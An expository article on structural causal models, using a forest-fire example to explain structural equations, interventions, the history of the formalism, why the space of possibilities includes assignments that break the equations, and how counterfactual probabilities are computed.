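# Structural causal models, counterfactual reasoning, and why the models include impossible assignments

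## Variables, structural functions and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of how a system produces its outcomes. It consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and functions, each of which determines the value of one variable from the values of others. Epidemiologists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers use these models to study what will happen if someone acts on a system, and what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Records of the system's past behaviour rarely answer these questions on their own.

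Both kinds of question go beyond what the system does when nobody interferes with it. SCMs handle them by using a space of possibilities that usually contains every combination of the variables' values, including some that violate the model's own functions. Why a model should include these "impossible" combinations, and whether it could do without them, is a puzzle about the foundations of causal reasoning. The puzzle is sharper for an agent that reasons about actions it will not take.

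### A model of a forest fire

A forest can catch fire because lightning strikes or because an arsonist drops a lit match. Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, introduces the formalism with this case, and a version with five variables is enough to show every part of it. Each variable takes the value 0 or 1:

- L is 1 if lightning strikes.
- MD is 1 if the arsonist drops a match.
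- FF is 1 if there is a forest fire.
- U_L stands for whatever decides whether lightning strikes, such as the weather.
- U_M stands for whatever decides whether the arsonist drops a match, such as his mood and his opportunities.

Three equations connect them:

L = U_L
MD = U_M
FF = max(L, MD)

The last one makes FF the larger of L and MD, so the forest burns if at least one cause is present. L, MD and FF are *endogenous* variables, which means that the model determines their values. U_L and U_M are *exogenous*, which means that factors outside the model determine their values.

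The general definition has the same parts. It begins with a *signature* (U, V, R). Here U collects the exogenous variables and V the endogenous ones, while R gives every variable X its range R(X), the set of values it can take. To this the modeller adds one *structural function* F_X for each endogenous variable X. In Halpern's version F_X takes as its input a value for every other variable in the model, exogenous or endogenous, and returns a value for X:

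F_X : ×R(Z), over all variables Z other than X → R(X)

The function for the fire, F_FF, therefore has four inputs (U_L, U_M, L and MD) and returns a value for each of their 16 combinations, although only L and MD affect the result. Other texts list only the inputs that matter. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses the notation v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i), where pa_i are the values of the variable's *parents*, the endogenous variables that enter its function, and u_i are the values of its exogenous inputs. *Structural causal models*, a chapter of lecture notes from Oxford's statistics department, starts from a graph and attaches a function to each node. These differences affect only the presentation. Statisticians often call the same object a "nonparametric structural equation model" because the definition doesn't restrict the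 form of the functions, which can be a maximum, a straight line or an arbitrary lookup table.

The structural equations depend on the modeller's choices. A modeller who writes FF = max(L, MD) assumes that the wood is dry and the air contains oxygen. If the wood is so wet that it needs two sources of fire to ignite, the right equation is FF = min(L, MD), and a modeller interested in dampness could add an exogenous variable for it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that two closely related models can lead to different conclusions about what caused a particular fire. They consider this an advantage because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better describes the forest, and people, especially lawyers, often have disputes of that kind.

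### Contexts and solutions

A *context* is one setting of all the exogenous variables. In *Subjective Causality* (2024), the set of contexts is the product of the exogenous ranges, so the forest has 2 × 2 = 4 contexts. An *assignment* gives a value to every variable, exogenous and endogenous, so the forest has 2⁵ = 32 assignments. A *solution* is an assignment that satisfies every structural equation.

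Finding the solution for a context is a matter of working through the equations in a sensible order. Take U_L = 1 and U_M = 0. The first equation gives L = 1, the second gives MD = 0, and the third then gives FF = max(1, 0) = 1. The four contexts come out like this:

| U_L | U_M | L | MD | FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

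Four of the 32 assignments are solutions. Each of the other 28 violates at least one equation. For example, some have lightning without the weather that causes it, and some have a dropped match but no fire.

Each context has exactly one solution because the model is *acyclic* (Halpern also uses the word "recursive"). This means that the endogenous variables can be put in an order, such as L, MD, FF, in which no variable's function depends on a later variable. The context alone determines the first variable, the context and the first variable determine the second, and so on. Each function returns exactly one value, so the context has exactly one solution. The same argument works in every acyclic model. Models with feedback loops can have several solutions in a context, or none.

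The pattern of dependence can also be drawn as a *causal graph*, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y if the function for Y depends on X. The graph for the forest is U_L → L → FF ← MD ← U_M. Authors often leave out the exogenous nodes, which reduces this graph to two arrows that meet at FF. In an acyclic model, no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, and a variable can affect only the variables downstream of it. The graph contains less information than the equations. For example, FF = max(L, MD) and FF = min(L, MD) have the same graph, but a lightning strike alone is enough for a fire only under the first equation.

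### Interventions

So far the equations only describe what happens when nobody interferes. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the structural equation of X with the constant x and leaves every other equation as it was. The result is a new model, a *submodel* of the first. For do(MD = 0), in which something stops the arsonist from dropping his match, the equations become:

L = U_L
MD = 0
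FF = max(L, MD)

One solves the submodel as before. In the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1, lightning strikes and the arsonist intends to drop a match. The first equation gives L = 1, the second gives MD = 0, and the third gives FF = max(1, 0) = 1, so the forest still burns. In the context U_L = 0, U_M = 1, the same intervention gives L = 0, MD = 0 and FF = 0, so it prevents the fire.

The intervention does not change the context. In the first of these two cases, U_M is still 1 after the intervention. The arsonist still has his motive and opportunity, but an outside force, whose causes the model leaves out, stops him. The solution of the submodel therefore has U_M = 1 and MD = 0, which is impossible in the original model, where MD = U_M.

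Authors differ slightly in how they write this. Halpern's submodel keeps MD as a variable with a constant equation. Halpern and Pearl delete the variable and write its value into the remaining functions, which leaves FF = max(L, 0), or FF = L. Both versions give FF the same value. On the causal graph, the operation deletes the arrows into MD and keeps the arrow out of it.

Observing that MD = 0, unlike intervening to set MD to 0, leaves all three equations in place and narrows down the possible contexts. Someone who sees that no match fell can infer from MD = U_M that U_M = 0, and can rule out the two contexts in which U_M = 1. Nobody could make this observation in the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1, because the match falls there. The intervention has a definite result in every context, including those in which the match would otherwise have fallen.

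Replacing one equation and keeping the others is legitimate only if the action being modeled leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption *autonomy*; Halpern and Pearl express it by treating each equation as a distinct mechanism that an outside action can modify without altering the rest. The assumption can fail, for example if the forest service stops the arsonist by sending out patrols that also stamp out any small fires they find. The action then changes the equation for FF as well as the one for MD, so do(MD = 0) gives the wrong forecast.

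The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has raised this worry about causal models in economics, because a policy may change many things besides its target. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, replies that in such a case the mistake is in the query. Someone who wants to know about patrols should ask for the effect of do(patrols), with the side effects written into the model, and should not treat do(MD = 0) as the same question. This seems logically right, but whoever poses the query still has to list the side effects, which is the hard part.

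A second condition is that "setting X to x" must mean something definite. Wang and colleagues note that these models typically assume this for every variable, and they mention obesity, defined as a body mass index over 30, as a classic treatment that does not meet the condition. People cross that threshold through diet, illness or medication, and there is little reason to expect all these routes to affect the heart in the same way.

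### Why "=" is not algebraic equality

In the structural equation FF = max(L, MD), the values of L and MD determine the value of FF, and not the other way round. Algebraic equality has no such direction, so X = Y + U and Y = X − U are equivalent in algebra. As structural equations they describe two different systems, because Y affects X in the first and X affects Y in the second.

Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign in a structural equation to assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side is evaluated and the result is stored in the variable on the left. In the model X = Y + U, with Y = 3 and U = 2, X is 5. An intervention that sets Y to 4 changes X to 6. If the intervention instead sets X to 10, Y stays at 3, because the intervention has replaced the only equation linking the two. In a model with the equation Y = X − U and the same value of U, setting X to 10 makes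 Y equal to 8, while setting Y doesn't affect X. Both models allow exactly the same triples of values for X, Y and U, so algebra on the unmodified equations can't reveal this difference, which appears only under intervention.

The forest example has the same asymmetry. If we observe no fire, we can infer that there was no lightning, since max(L, MD) = 0 requires L = 0. But if firefighters keep the forest from burning, do(FF = 0), they do not stop the lightning, because L still equals U_L in the submodel. Bareinboim and colleagues write v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i), using an arrow to show this direction. Most authors keep the "=" and rely on the convention that the equation determines the variable on its left.

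### Probability over contexts

In practice nobody knows the context exactly. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore include a fourth item in the definition of an SCM, a probability distribution P(U) over the settings of the exogenous variables. The functions remain deterministic, and all the randomness sits in the context. Since each context u of an acyclic model has one solution, the probability of u passes to the endogenous values in that solution. The probability of a combination v of endogenous values is then the total probability of the contexts that lead to it:

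P(V = v) = the sum of P(u) over all contexts u whose solution contains v

The formula for an intervention is the same and uses the same P(U), but the solutions of the submodel replace those of the original model.

Now suppose that the arsonist prefers to work during thunderstorms, so that the lightning will get the blame. U_L and U_M then tend to go together. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they fit the story:

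| U_L | U_M | P(u) | MD | FF | FF under do(MD = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without intervention, the probability of a fire is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. If an observer sees that no match was dropped, only the first two contexts remain possible. Their total probability is 0.6, and the forest burns only in the second, so P(FF = 1 | MD = 0) = 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If someone instead prevents the match from being dropped, all four contexts remain possible, and the forest burns in the second and fourth, so P(FF = 1 | do(MD = 0)) = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The two probabilities differ because the arsonist's choice depends on the weather. Seeing that he dropped no match is therefore evidence of a clear sky, but preventing him from dropping one provides no evidence about the sky. A forest service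 that used the 0.17 from its records to predict the effect of a crackdown on arson would underestimate the remaining risk of fire.

If U_L and U_M were independent, the two numbers would be equal, since both would be the probability of lightning. But independence of the exogenous variables is an extra assumption, and Wang and colleagues distinguish the general model from the stronger one that includes it.

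Bareinboim and colleagues call observing and intervening "seeing" and "doing", and add a third activity, "imagining". An example of imagining is asking whether the forest would have burned if the arsonist had not dropped a match, given that he did drop one and the forest did burn. This question combines an observation with an intervention that contradicts it, and requires a separate calculation.

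### Where the formalism came from

The geneticist Sewall Wright was the first to express such assumptions mathematically. In *The Method of Path Coefficients*, Wright (1934) dates his method to papers of 1918 to 1921 and describes it as a way to relate the correlations among the variables of a system to the functional relations among them. He drew diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, attached a coefficient to each arrow, and calculated which correlations the diagram implied. He could then calculate the coefficients from measured correlations. Critics accused him of trying to derive causation from correlation. In *Causal Inference*, an interview about the history of the field, Pearl (2022) recounts Wright's answer that the conclusions came from the correlations together with causal assumptions he had stated openly.

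Economists arrived at structural equations by a separate road, and for a long time they were unsure what the equations meant. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo took up the question in 1943. In Pearl's presentation of his argument, a modeller writes down two equations with error terms ε₁ and ε₂:

y = ax + ε₁
x = by + ε₂

To explain what a means, Haavelmo proposed to consider "not a problem of passive predictions, but a problem of government planning". If a government controls x and watches y, then y changes by a for every unit change in x. In general, a differs from the slope of a line fitted to data on x and y. For example, if a = 0, b = 1, and the errors are independent with equal variance, then y = ε₁ and x = ε₁ + ε₂. A line fitted to predict y from x then has a slope of 1/2, although x has no influence on y. In Haavelmo's own example, the government holds national income at a chosen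 level. He modelled this by adding a term for public expenditure to the equation for income, adjusted to keep income constant, and leaving the equations for consumption and private investment unchanged.

This reading was slow to win acceptance. In 1992 the statistician Nanny Wermuth still objected to the economist Arthur Goldberger that the coefficient a could not mean what he claimed, because ax differs from the average of y among cases with that value of x. Pearl remarks that each side quoted Haavelmo against the other and that both were right, since the coefficient is meaningful as the result of an experiment but not as a property of the observed distribution.

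In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, Wold and Strotz (1960) set out to define when a parameter in a system of simultaneous equations has a causal interpretation. They argued that a system with mutual dependence either approximates an underlying causal chain or describes that chain in equilibrium. The computer scientist Pearl credits them with "wiping out" the equation for the variable that a policy controls, which they did to simulate fixing a price. In the early 1990s the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines applied this operation to graphs by deleting arrows. Pearl developed it into the do-operator and a set of rules, the do-calculus, for turning expressions that contain do into ones that one can estimate from ordinary data.

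Most of this history comes from Pearl, who is a party to it and says he fundamentally disagrees with the three other scholars the same journal interviewed. The formal definition is less contentious. The version with a signature and one function per endogenous variable goes back to Joseph Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), which also gave a complete set of axioms for statements about what would happen under interventions. By Pearl's account, those axioms settled a long-running dispute by establishing that structural models are logically equivalent to the rival notation of *potential outcomes*. In that notation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923, Y(1) and Y(0) are the results that the same person would have with and without a treatment.

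## Why the universe contains assignments that break the equations

Interventions can produce combinations of values that no solution of the original model contains, such as U_M = 1 with MD = 0 in the forest. These results are usually represented by including them from the start in the model's space of possibilities, its *universe*. In the standard reading, the universe is the set of all assignments, the full product of the variables' ranges. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), for example, defines a causal graphical model by starting with such a product for the endogenous variables and then adding the graph.

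### Possible and impossible worlds

Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, calls every complete assignment in the product a "world". The worlds that satisfy all the structural equations form a set R of possible worlds, and the rest are impossible worlds. In the forest example, R has 4 members and the other 28 worlds are impossible.

An assignment is "impossible" here if it breaks the model's equations, even if it isn't self-contradictory. One of Miao's examples has five real-valued variables and three equations, B = A², D = B + C and E = 7C. Giving all five variables the value 2 violates every equation, so the model never produces that assignment, but there is nothing self-contradictory about it. Giving A the imaginary number i doesn't produce an assignment at all, because i is outside A's range, so the universe doesn't contain it. Some impossibilities only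 show up in a calculation. D = −10 and E = 7 are each possible alone, but together they require C = 1 and B = −11, and no real number has the square −11.

One can think of the equations as filters on the product. The forest example starts with 32 assignments. The equation L = U_L leaves 16, MD = U_M then leaves 8, and FF = max(L, MD) leaves the 4 solutions. An equation that held everywhere in the universe would filter out nothing, which is already a modest reason to start from a larger set than R.

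Whether an assignment is impossible can depend on the exogenous variables alone. In the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1, the intervention do(MD = 0) gives L = 1, MD = 0 and FF = 1. The same three values occur without an intervention in the context U_L = 1, U_M = 0, when lightning strikes and the arsonist stays at home. The intervention's assignment breaks an equation only because it combines these values with U_M = 1. Someone who recorded only L, MD and FF could therefore watch this intervention and notice nothing unusual. Of the eight endogenous *states* (settings of L, MD and FF), four satisfy FF = max(L, MD) and occur in some context without an intervention. The other four, such as a fire with neither lightning nor a match, require an intervention.

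### Every assignment is the result of some intervention

The main argument for the full product starts with any assignment (u, v), where u is a context and v gives a value to every endogenous variable. The intervention do(V = v) replaces every structural equation with a constant, so the submodel's only solution in context u is (u, v). Every assignment in the product is therefore the solution of some submodel, so a universe that contains the result of every intervention in every context must be the whole product.

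The argument relies on interventions that set many variables at once. In the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1, the reachable states depend on how many variables one may set:

| Variables set | States this adds, as (L, MD, FF) | States reached so far |
|---|---|---|
| at most one | (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) | 4 |
| two | (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) | 7 |
| three | (0, 0, 1) | 8 |

The number of variables one must set to reach an assignment equals the number of equations it violates, because a variable whose equation fails must be set by intervention and the others can be left to their equations. Across all four contexts, 4 assignments violate no equation, 12 violate one, 12 violate two and 4 violate all three. A modeller who allows interventions on only one variable at a time needs 16 assignments, half of the product.

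*Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) describes whether all endogenous variables should be open to intervention as a contentious question. Work on SCMs usually assumes that they all are. Statisticians in the tradition of Donald Rubin, who developed the potential-outcomes approach, hold that there is "no causation without manipulation", and so admit only some interventions. If the forest service can intervene on the match but not on lightning or directly on the fire, the universe needs only the 8 assignments that satisfy L = U_L and FF = max(L, MD). Four of these are the original solutions, and the other four have MD ≠ U_M.

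Miao reaches the same 8 assignments without mentioning interventions. Deleting the equation for MD makes MD another exogenous variable, free to take either value. Miao calls the result a "sub-SFM" (SFM is short for "structural functional model") and presents it as a generalisation of the operation that cuts the arrows into a variable. Deleting all three equations frees all the variables and brings back the 32 assignments. The closure argument therefore requires only that each mechanism can be removed while the others stay in place, and it doesn't depend on any particular idea of an outside force.

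Still, the closure argument seems weakest for the assignments that are hardest to reach. In the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1, we can get a fire with no lightning and no match only by overriding all three equations. The result is then just the values we set, so we learn nothing about forests from it. The argument shows that the product is the smallest universe closed under *all* interventions, but not why we should care about every point in it.

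A better reason to keep the rarely used points is that a smaller universe would depend on the equations. Suppose one modeller uses FF = max(L, MD) and another, who thinks the wood is wet, uses FF = min(L, MD). In the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1, the intervention do(MD = 0) gives the state (1, 0, 1) for the first modeller and (1, 0, 0) for the second. If each kept only the points that single interventions can reach, they would disagree about which points exist. With the full product, they share a universe and disagree only about the equation for FF. Halpern also uses the full set of assignments to U and V when he translates causal models into possible-worlds structures.

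In the extreme case, a model with feedback loops has no solutions at all. Miao gives the example A = B + 1, B = A + 1, which no real numbers satisfy, so every assignment is impossible. Yet do(A = 3) replaces the first equation with A = 3, which gives B = 4. A universe restricted to solutions would be empty, even though the model determines the results of interventions like this one. Miao excludes models with feedback loops because acyclic models have solutions whatever functions they contain, but is unsure whether this guarantee justifies leaving out the systems that need such loops.

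The full product can also be too large. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) adds a set C of permitted assignments to the model, which can exclude combinations that violate a definition or a unit conversion. The standard model is the special case in which C is the whole product and every endogenous variable has an equation.

### Causal direction lies outside the solutions

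A second argument for going beyond the solutions needs only an intervention on one variable. The structural equations X = Y + U and Y = X − U have the same solutions but respond differently to interventions, and a simpler pair of models shows where such a difference is recorded. Imagine two beacons on neighbouring hills. U is 1 if a lookout sights a fleet, and X and Y are 1 if the respective beacons burn. In one arrangement, the keeper of X watches the lookout and the keeper of Y watches X:

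X = U
Y = X

In the other arrangement, the keeper of Y watches the lookout and the keeper of X watches Y:

Y = U
X = Y

The graphs are U → X → Y and U → Y → X. If nobody interferes, both beacons burn when there is a fleet and neither burns otherwise. Both models therefore have only two solutions, (U, X, Y) = (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

Suppose the lookout has sighted a fleet, so U = 1, and someone puts out beacon X, which is the intervention do(X = 0). Under U → X → Y, the keeper of Y sees no fire, so Y = 0. Under U → Y → X, the keeper of Y has already heard from the lookout, so Y = 1. The results are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and each is impossible in both unmodified models.

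Adding probabilities to the solutions doesn't show which arrangement is in place. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* makes the general point that association between two variables is symmetric and so doesn't distinguish cause from effect, which is why causal graphical models add arrows.

Miao holds that causality consists of functions from causes to effects, and explains its asymmetry by the fact that many functions have no inverse. This explains the forest fire, since lightning guarantees a fire but a fire doesn't guarantee lightning. It doesn't explain the beacons, because each variable is a copy of the other, so either one determines the other throughout R. Miao accepts that different models can have the same R and calls such models "semantically equivalent". The difference between U → X → Y and U → Y → X must then come from the graph and the functions, which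 Miao lists separately in each model.

The full product doesn't separate them either, since both models have the same eight assignments. To find the difference one has to look at individual entries of the structural functions. In Halpern's format, the function F_Y takes the values of U and X as inputs:

| U | X | Y under U → X → Y | Y under U → Y → X | Does this input occur without intervention? |
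|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The two versions of F_Y differ on exactly the inputs that never occur in the undisturbed system. If the modeller defined F_Y only on the inputs that do occur, both models would have the same F_Y, and the same is true of F_X. So structural functions need values for the other inputs too, which is why the definition makes the domain of F_X the product of all the other variables' ranges.

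The same is true of the forest-fire model. F_FF has 16 combinations of inputs, but only the 4 with L = U_L and MD = U_M occur without intervention. The rival function FF = max(U_L, U_M) agrees with FF = max(L, MD) on those 4, but under it the weather and the arsonist's mood set the forest alight directly. In the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1, the forest would then burn even if both the lightning and the match were prevented. The claim that the fire depends directly only on L and MD is therefore about the other 12 combinations, which occur only under intervention.

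If FF has only L and MD as inputs, as in most textbooks, all four combinations of inputs occur, but only because lightning and the match can occur separately. If the arsonist dropped a match during every lightning strike and at no other time, L and MD would always be equal. The functions max(L, MD) and min(L, MD) would then produce identical solutions, but stopping the match during a storm would still prevent the fire under min and not under max.

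This argument uses only do(X = 0), so someone who rejects interventions that set every variable at once can't dismiss it on those grounds. But its conclusion is also narrower, requiring only that the *functions* cover combinations of values that never occur. It leaves open whether these combinations must be *points* of the universe, and several frameworks treat them differently.

### Contexts as the only points

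The potential-outcomes framework keeps a set of units, usually people in a study, and records for each unit u and each intervention x the value Y_x(u) that the outcome Y would have. The contexts of the forest can serve as the units. If the only intervention of interest is on the match, the whole model fits into a small table:

| U_L | U_M | MD | FF | FF if MD = 0 | FF if MD = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
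| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are four points, and none violates an equation. The impossible combination of U_M = 1 and MD = 0 is still in the table, but it is split between a row and a column heading. In the third row, for example, the match falls and the forest burns, and the fifth column shows that it would not have burned without the match.

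With a model of this type, the modeller doesn't need structural functions and can leave out any intervention that seems meaningless or irrelevant, such as do(FF = 0). Ibeling and Icard note that such a model may define one variable's outcome under an intervention and leave another's undefined.

The cost is that the columns have no built-in connection to each other. Nothing in the format stops someone from changing the last entry of the third row to 0. The table would then describe a forest in which the match falls and there is a fire, but in which there would be no fire if the match fell. To exclude such tables one has to impose requirements that an SCM satisfies automatically. Ibeling and Icard use three, in which w stands for any intervention, possibly an empty one:

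- *Effectiveness*: if an intervention sets Y to y, then Y = y.
- *Composition*: if Y = y and Z = z under w, then Z = z still holds when one adds the intervention Y = y to w.
- *Reversibility*: if adding Z = z to w gives Y = y, and adding Y = y to w gives Z = z, then Y = y holds under w alone.

To see why composition holds in an SCM, suppose the solution under w has Y = y. Adding do(Y = y) replaces the equation for Y with Y = y, which the solution already satisfies, and changes no other equation. The old solution therefore also solves the new submodel. Each submodel has only one solution in a given context, so Z keeps its value.

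A potential-outcomes model is *full* if it has an outcome for every variable under every intervention. Assuming effectiveness, Ibeling and Icard prove that an SCM can represent a potential-outcomes model exactly when the model can be extended to a full one that satisfies composition and reversibility. The logical equivalence that Pearl claims between the two notations therefore depends on these conditions.

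Requiring a full table also brings back the impossible assignments. In the forest, each of the three endogenous variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, so there are 3³ = 27 interventions, counting the empty one. A full table has 27 × 4 = 108 entries, each of them a state of L, MD and FF. Eight of the interventions set all three variables, and by effectiveness they produce all eight states in every context. Each of the 32 assignments therefore appears in the table as a context paired with a state. There are still only four points because the modeller has moved the other assignments into the entries.

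Some statisticians doubt that composition always holds, and potential outcomes don't require it. Ibeling and Icard construct a case in which it fails. In a drug version of their example, a patient takes a low dose and recovers, but would not have recovered on a high dose. If the modeller merges the two doses into a single value, "treated", the patient was treated and recovered, yet the table lists the outcome of the intervention "treated" as no recovery. The model that keeps the doses separate satisfies all the requirements. Ibeling and Icard also prove that every potential-outcomes model can be produced by merging values or variables in a model that an SCM can represent. This suggests that when composition fails, the variables are too coarse. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable finer model exists mathematically, and its variables need not correspond to anything measurable.

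Beckers and colleagues mention an even more permissive option, proposed by Spencer Peters and Halpern, which abandons equations and treats a causal model as a mapping from pairs of a context and an intervention to states. Such a mapping can cover only the allowed interventions, but it has to list separately each result that an SCM would derive from a few reusable functions. In the forest example, an SCM can calculate all 108 entries from 8 function values (two for L, two for MD and four for FF).

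### Points built from independent factors

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant starts from a set of outcomes and then looks for variables. He objects that Pearl's method for inferring causes from data takes the list of variables as given, so a doctor who has misidentified a symptom begins with the wrong list. One could instead consider every variable definable on the set of outcomes, but many of these are deterministic functions of each other, which standard causal graphs handle badly.

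Garrabrant's alternative is a *factored set*. A variable divides the set of points into parts, one for each of its values. A collection of such divisions is a factorization if choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one point. In the forest example, the points are the four contexts, and U_L and U_M factorize them because choosing a value for each determines the context. Every other variable is a function of the context. L divides the contexts in the same way as U_L, and FF separates the context U_L = 0, U_M = 0 from the other three. This universe has no impossible assignments, since L cannot differ from U_L in any context.

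The framework can still recover some causal order. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. L has the history {U_L} and FF has the history {U_L, U_M}. Garrabrant counts L as earlier than FF because L's history is a subset of FF's.

But in the beacon example, if the only points are U = 0 and U = 1, then U, X and Y all divide them in the same way and have the same history. This removes the difference between U → X → Y and U → Y → X.

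Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, describe a construction that restores it. They start from a causal graph and introduce one factor for every variable *and every combination of its parents' values*. For the graph L → FF ← MD, this gives one factor for L, one for MD and four for FF, each with two values, so there are 2⁶ = 64 points. A point might look like this:

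- L = 1 and MD = 0.
- FF is 0 for (L, MD) = (0, 0), and 1 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

The value of FF at this point is the entry for L = 1 and MD = 0, which is 1. The other three entries don't affect this value. They give the values FF would take for other combinations of L and MD. For the beacons, the graph X → Y gives X one factor and Y two more of its own, so the history of X is strictly contained in the history of Y. The graph Y → X reverses this.

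No point of the new universe breaks an equation, because each point contains the rule that determines FF. The unused inputs are now coordinates of the point rather than part of the function's domain. The new universe is also larger, with 64 points in place of the original 32 assignments. If the modeller is certain that FF = max(L, MD), only 4 of the 64 points matter, and the other 60 describe forests in which a different rule determines FF.

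The advantage is that any function of the variables can be treated as a variable in its own right. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the temperature of a gas, which is a deterministic function of the energies of its particles. They prove that the histories of two variables share no factor exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent, and they prove a corresponding result for independence given a third variable. These results apply to sums and averages as well as to the nodes of a graph.

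The method still needs products. Suppose the arsonist never works under a clear sky, which removes the context U_L = 0, U_M = 1. Three contexts remain, and Garrabrant shows that a set with a prime number of points has only a trivial factorization, with the whole set as a single factor. Restoring the missing context with probability zero doesn't help, because the factors must be independent and here the match depends on the weather. The modeller needs other factors: whether there is a storm, what the arsonist would do in a storm, and what he would do under a clear sky. Each point then includes his response to weather that doesn't occur at that point.

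### Pairs of worlds

The most recent proposal, *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026), also takes a product, but the factors are the sets of outcomes for each world, so one point describes the actual and the counterfactual world together. In the forest example, L, MD and FF give each world 8 outcomes, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 points. A probability measure over these points determines how the worlds are related. They can be independent, so that facts about one are no evidence about the other, or synchronised, so that corresponding events occur in both or in neither, or anything in between.

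Interventions enter separately, as *causal kernels*. A kernel takes a set of coordinates and the values one sets them to, and gives a probability distribution over the whole space. Park and colleagues require that setting nothing leaves the original probabilities unchanged and that coordinates keep the values one sets them to. The framework has no structural equations for an assignment to break. It allows feedback loops and background variables that the modelled system affects in turn. Both are common in economics, but the standard method of computing counterfactuals excludes such background variables.

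The kernels must still be defined for every setting of the chosen coordinates, including settings with probability zero, so the model still contains information about inputs that never occur. It can also require the modeller to supply much more information than an SCM does. Each of the six coordinates can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which gives up to 3⁶ = 729 distributions before any further restrictions. In an SCM, three equations and a distribution over contexts generate all the corresponding answers, because the model stipulates that both worlds have the same context and the same equations, apart from those the intervention replaces. Park and colleagues let the modeller choose how the worlds are connected, so the modeller has to decide how much of the actual storm carries over to the world without the match.

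## How a counterfactual is computed

Take a forest that has burned, and ask whether it would have burned if the arsonist had not dropped a match. The fact that it burned, FF = 1, helps to identify the context, and the supposition, MD = 0, determines which submodel to solve in that context. Pearl divides the calculation into three steps:

1. *Abduction*: update the probability of each context on the evidence, using the unmodified equations.
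2. *Action*: replace the equation of the variable in the supposition with a constant.
3. *Prediction*: solve the submodel in each context, and add up the updated probabilities of the contexts in which the outcome occurs.

"Abduction" is a term from logic for reasoning backwards from an observation to whatever would explain it. In symbols, let Y_x(u) be the value of Y in context u under the intervention do(X = x), and let e be the evidence. The probability that Y would have been y if X had been x is then

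P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ_u P(u | e) · 1[Y_x(u) = y]

The last factor is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Y_x(u) has a definite value in each context, so all the uncertainty in the answer comes from P(u | e). If the exogenous variables are continuous, an integral replaces the sum, as in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026). The calculation requires the structural functions and the distribution over contexts, and records of the system's normal behaviour may not be enough to determine them.

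### The probability that the forest would have burned anyway

Suppose this time that the weather and the arsonist are independent, with P(U_L = 1) = 0.1 and P(U_M = 1) = 0.2. An observer sees a fire and knows nothing else.

| U_L | U_M | P(u) | FF | P(u) given FF = 1 | FF under do(MD = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.286 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.643 | 0 |
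| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.071 | 1 |

In the abduction step, the observer rules out the context U_L = 0, U_M = 0, in which there is no fire. The probabilities of the other three contexts add up to 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.28, which is the probability of the evidence. Dividing each of their probabilities by 0.28 gives the fifth column. The action step replaces MD = U_M with MD = 0. In the resulting submodel, the forest burns exactly when lightning strikes, which it does in the second and fourth rows. The answer is therefore (0.08 + 0.02)/0.28, or about 0.36.

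The plain intervention, which uses no evidence about a fire, gives P(FF = 1 | do(MD = 0)) = 0.1, the probability of lightning. The counterfactual probability is higher because the fire is evidence of lightning, and lightning would have burned the forest even without the arsonist. Out of 100 such forests, about 28 burn, and 10 of those 28 would have burned even without a match.

Engineers who build *driving world models*, AI systems that generate video of how a traffic scene continues, face the same choice. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) contrasts "direct prediction", which uses only the scene so far and a new action, with counterfactual prediction, which also uses the recording of what happened next. Like the observed fire, the recording contains information about the state of the world that the earlier scene lacks, such as what the other drivers were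 about to do.

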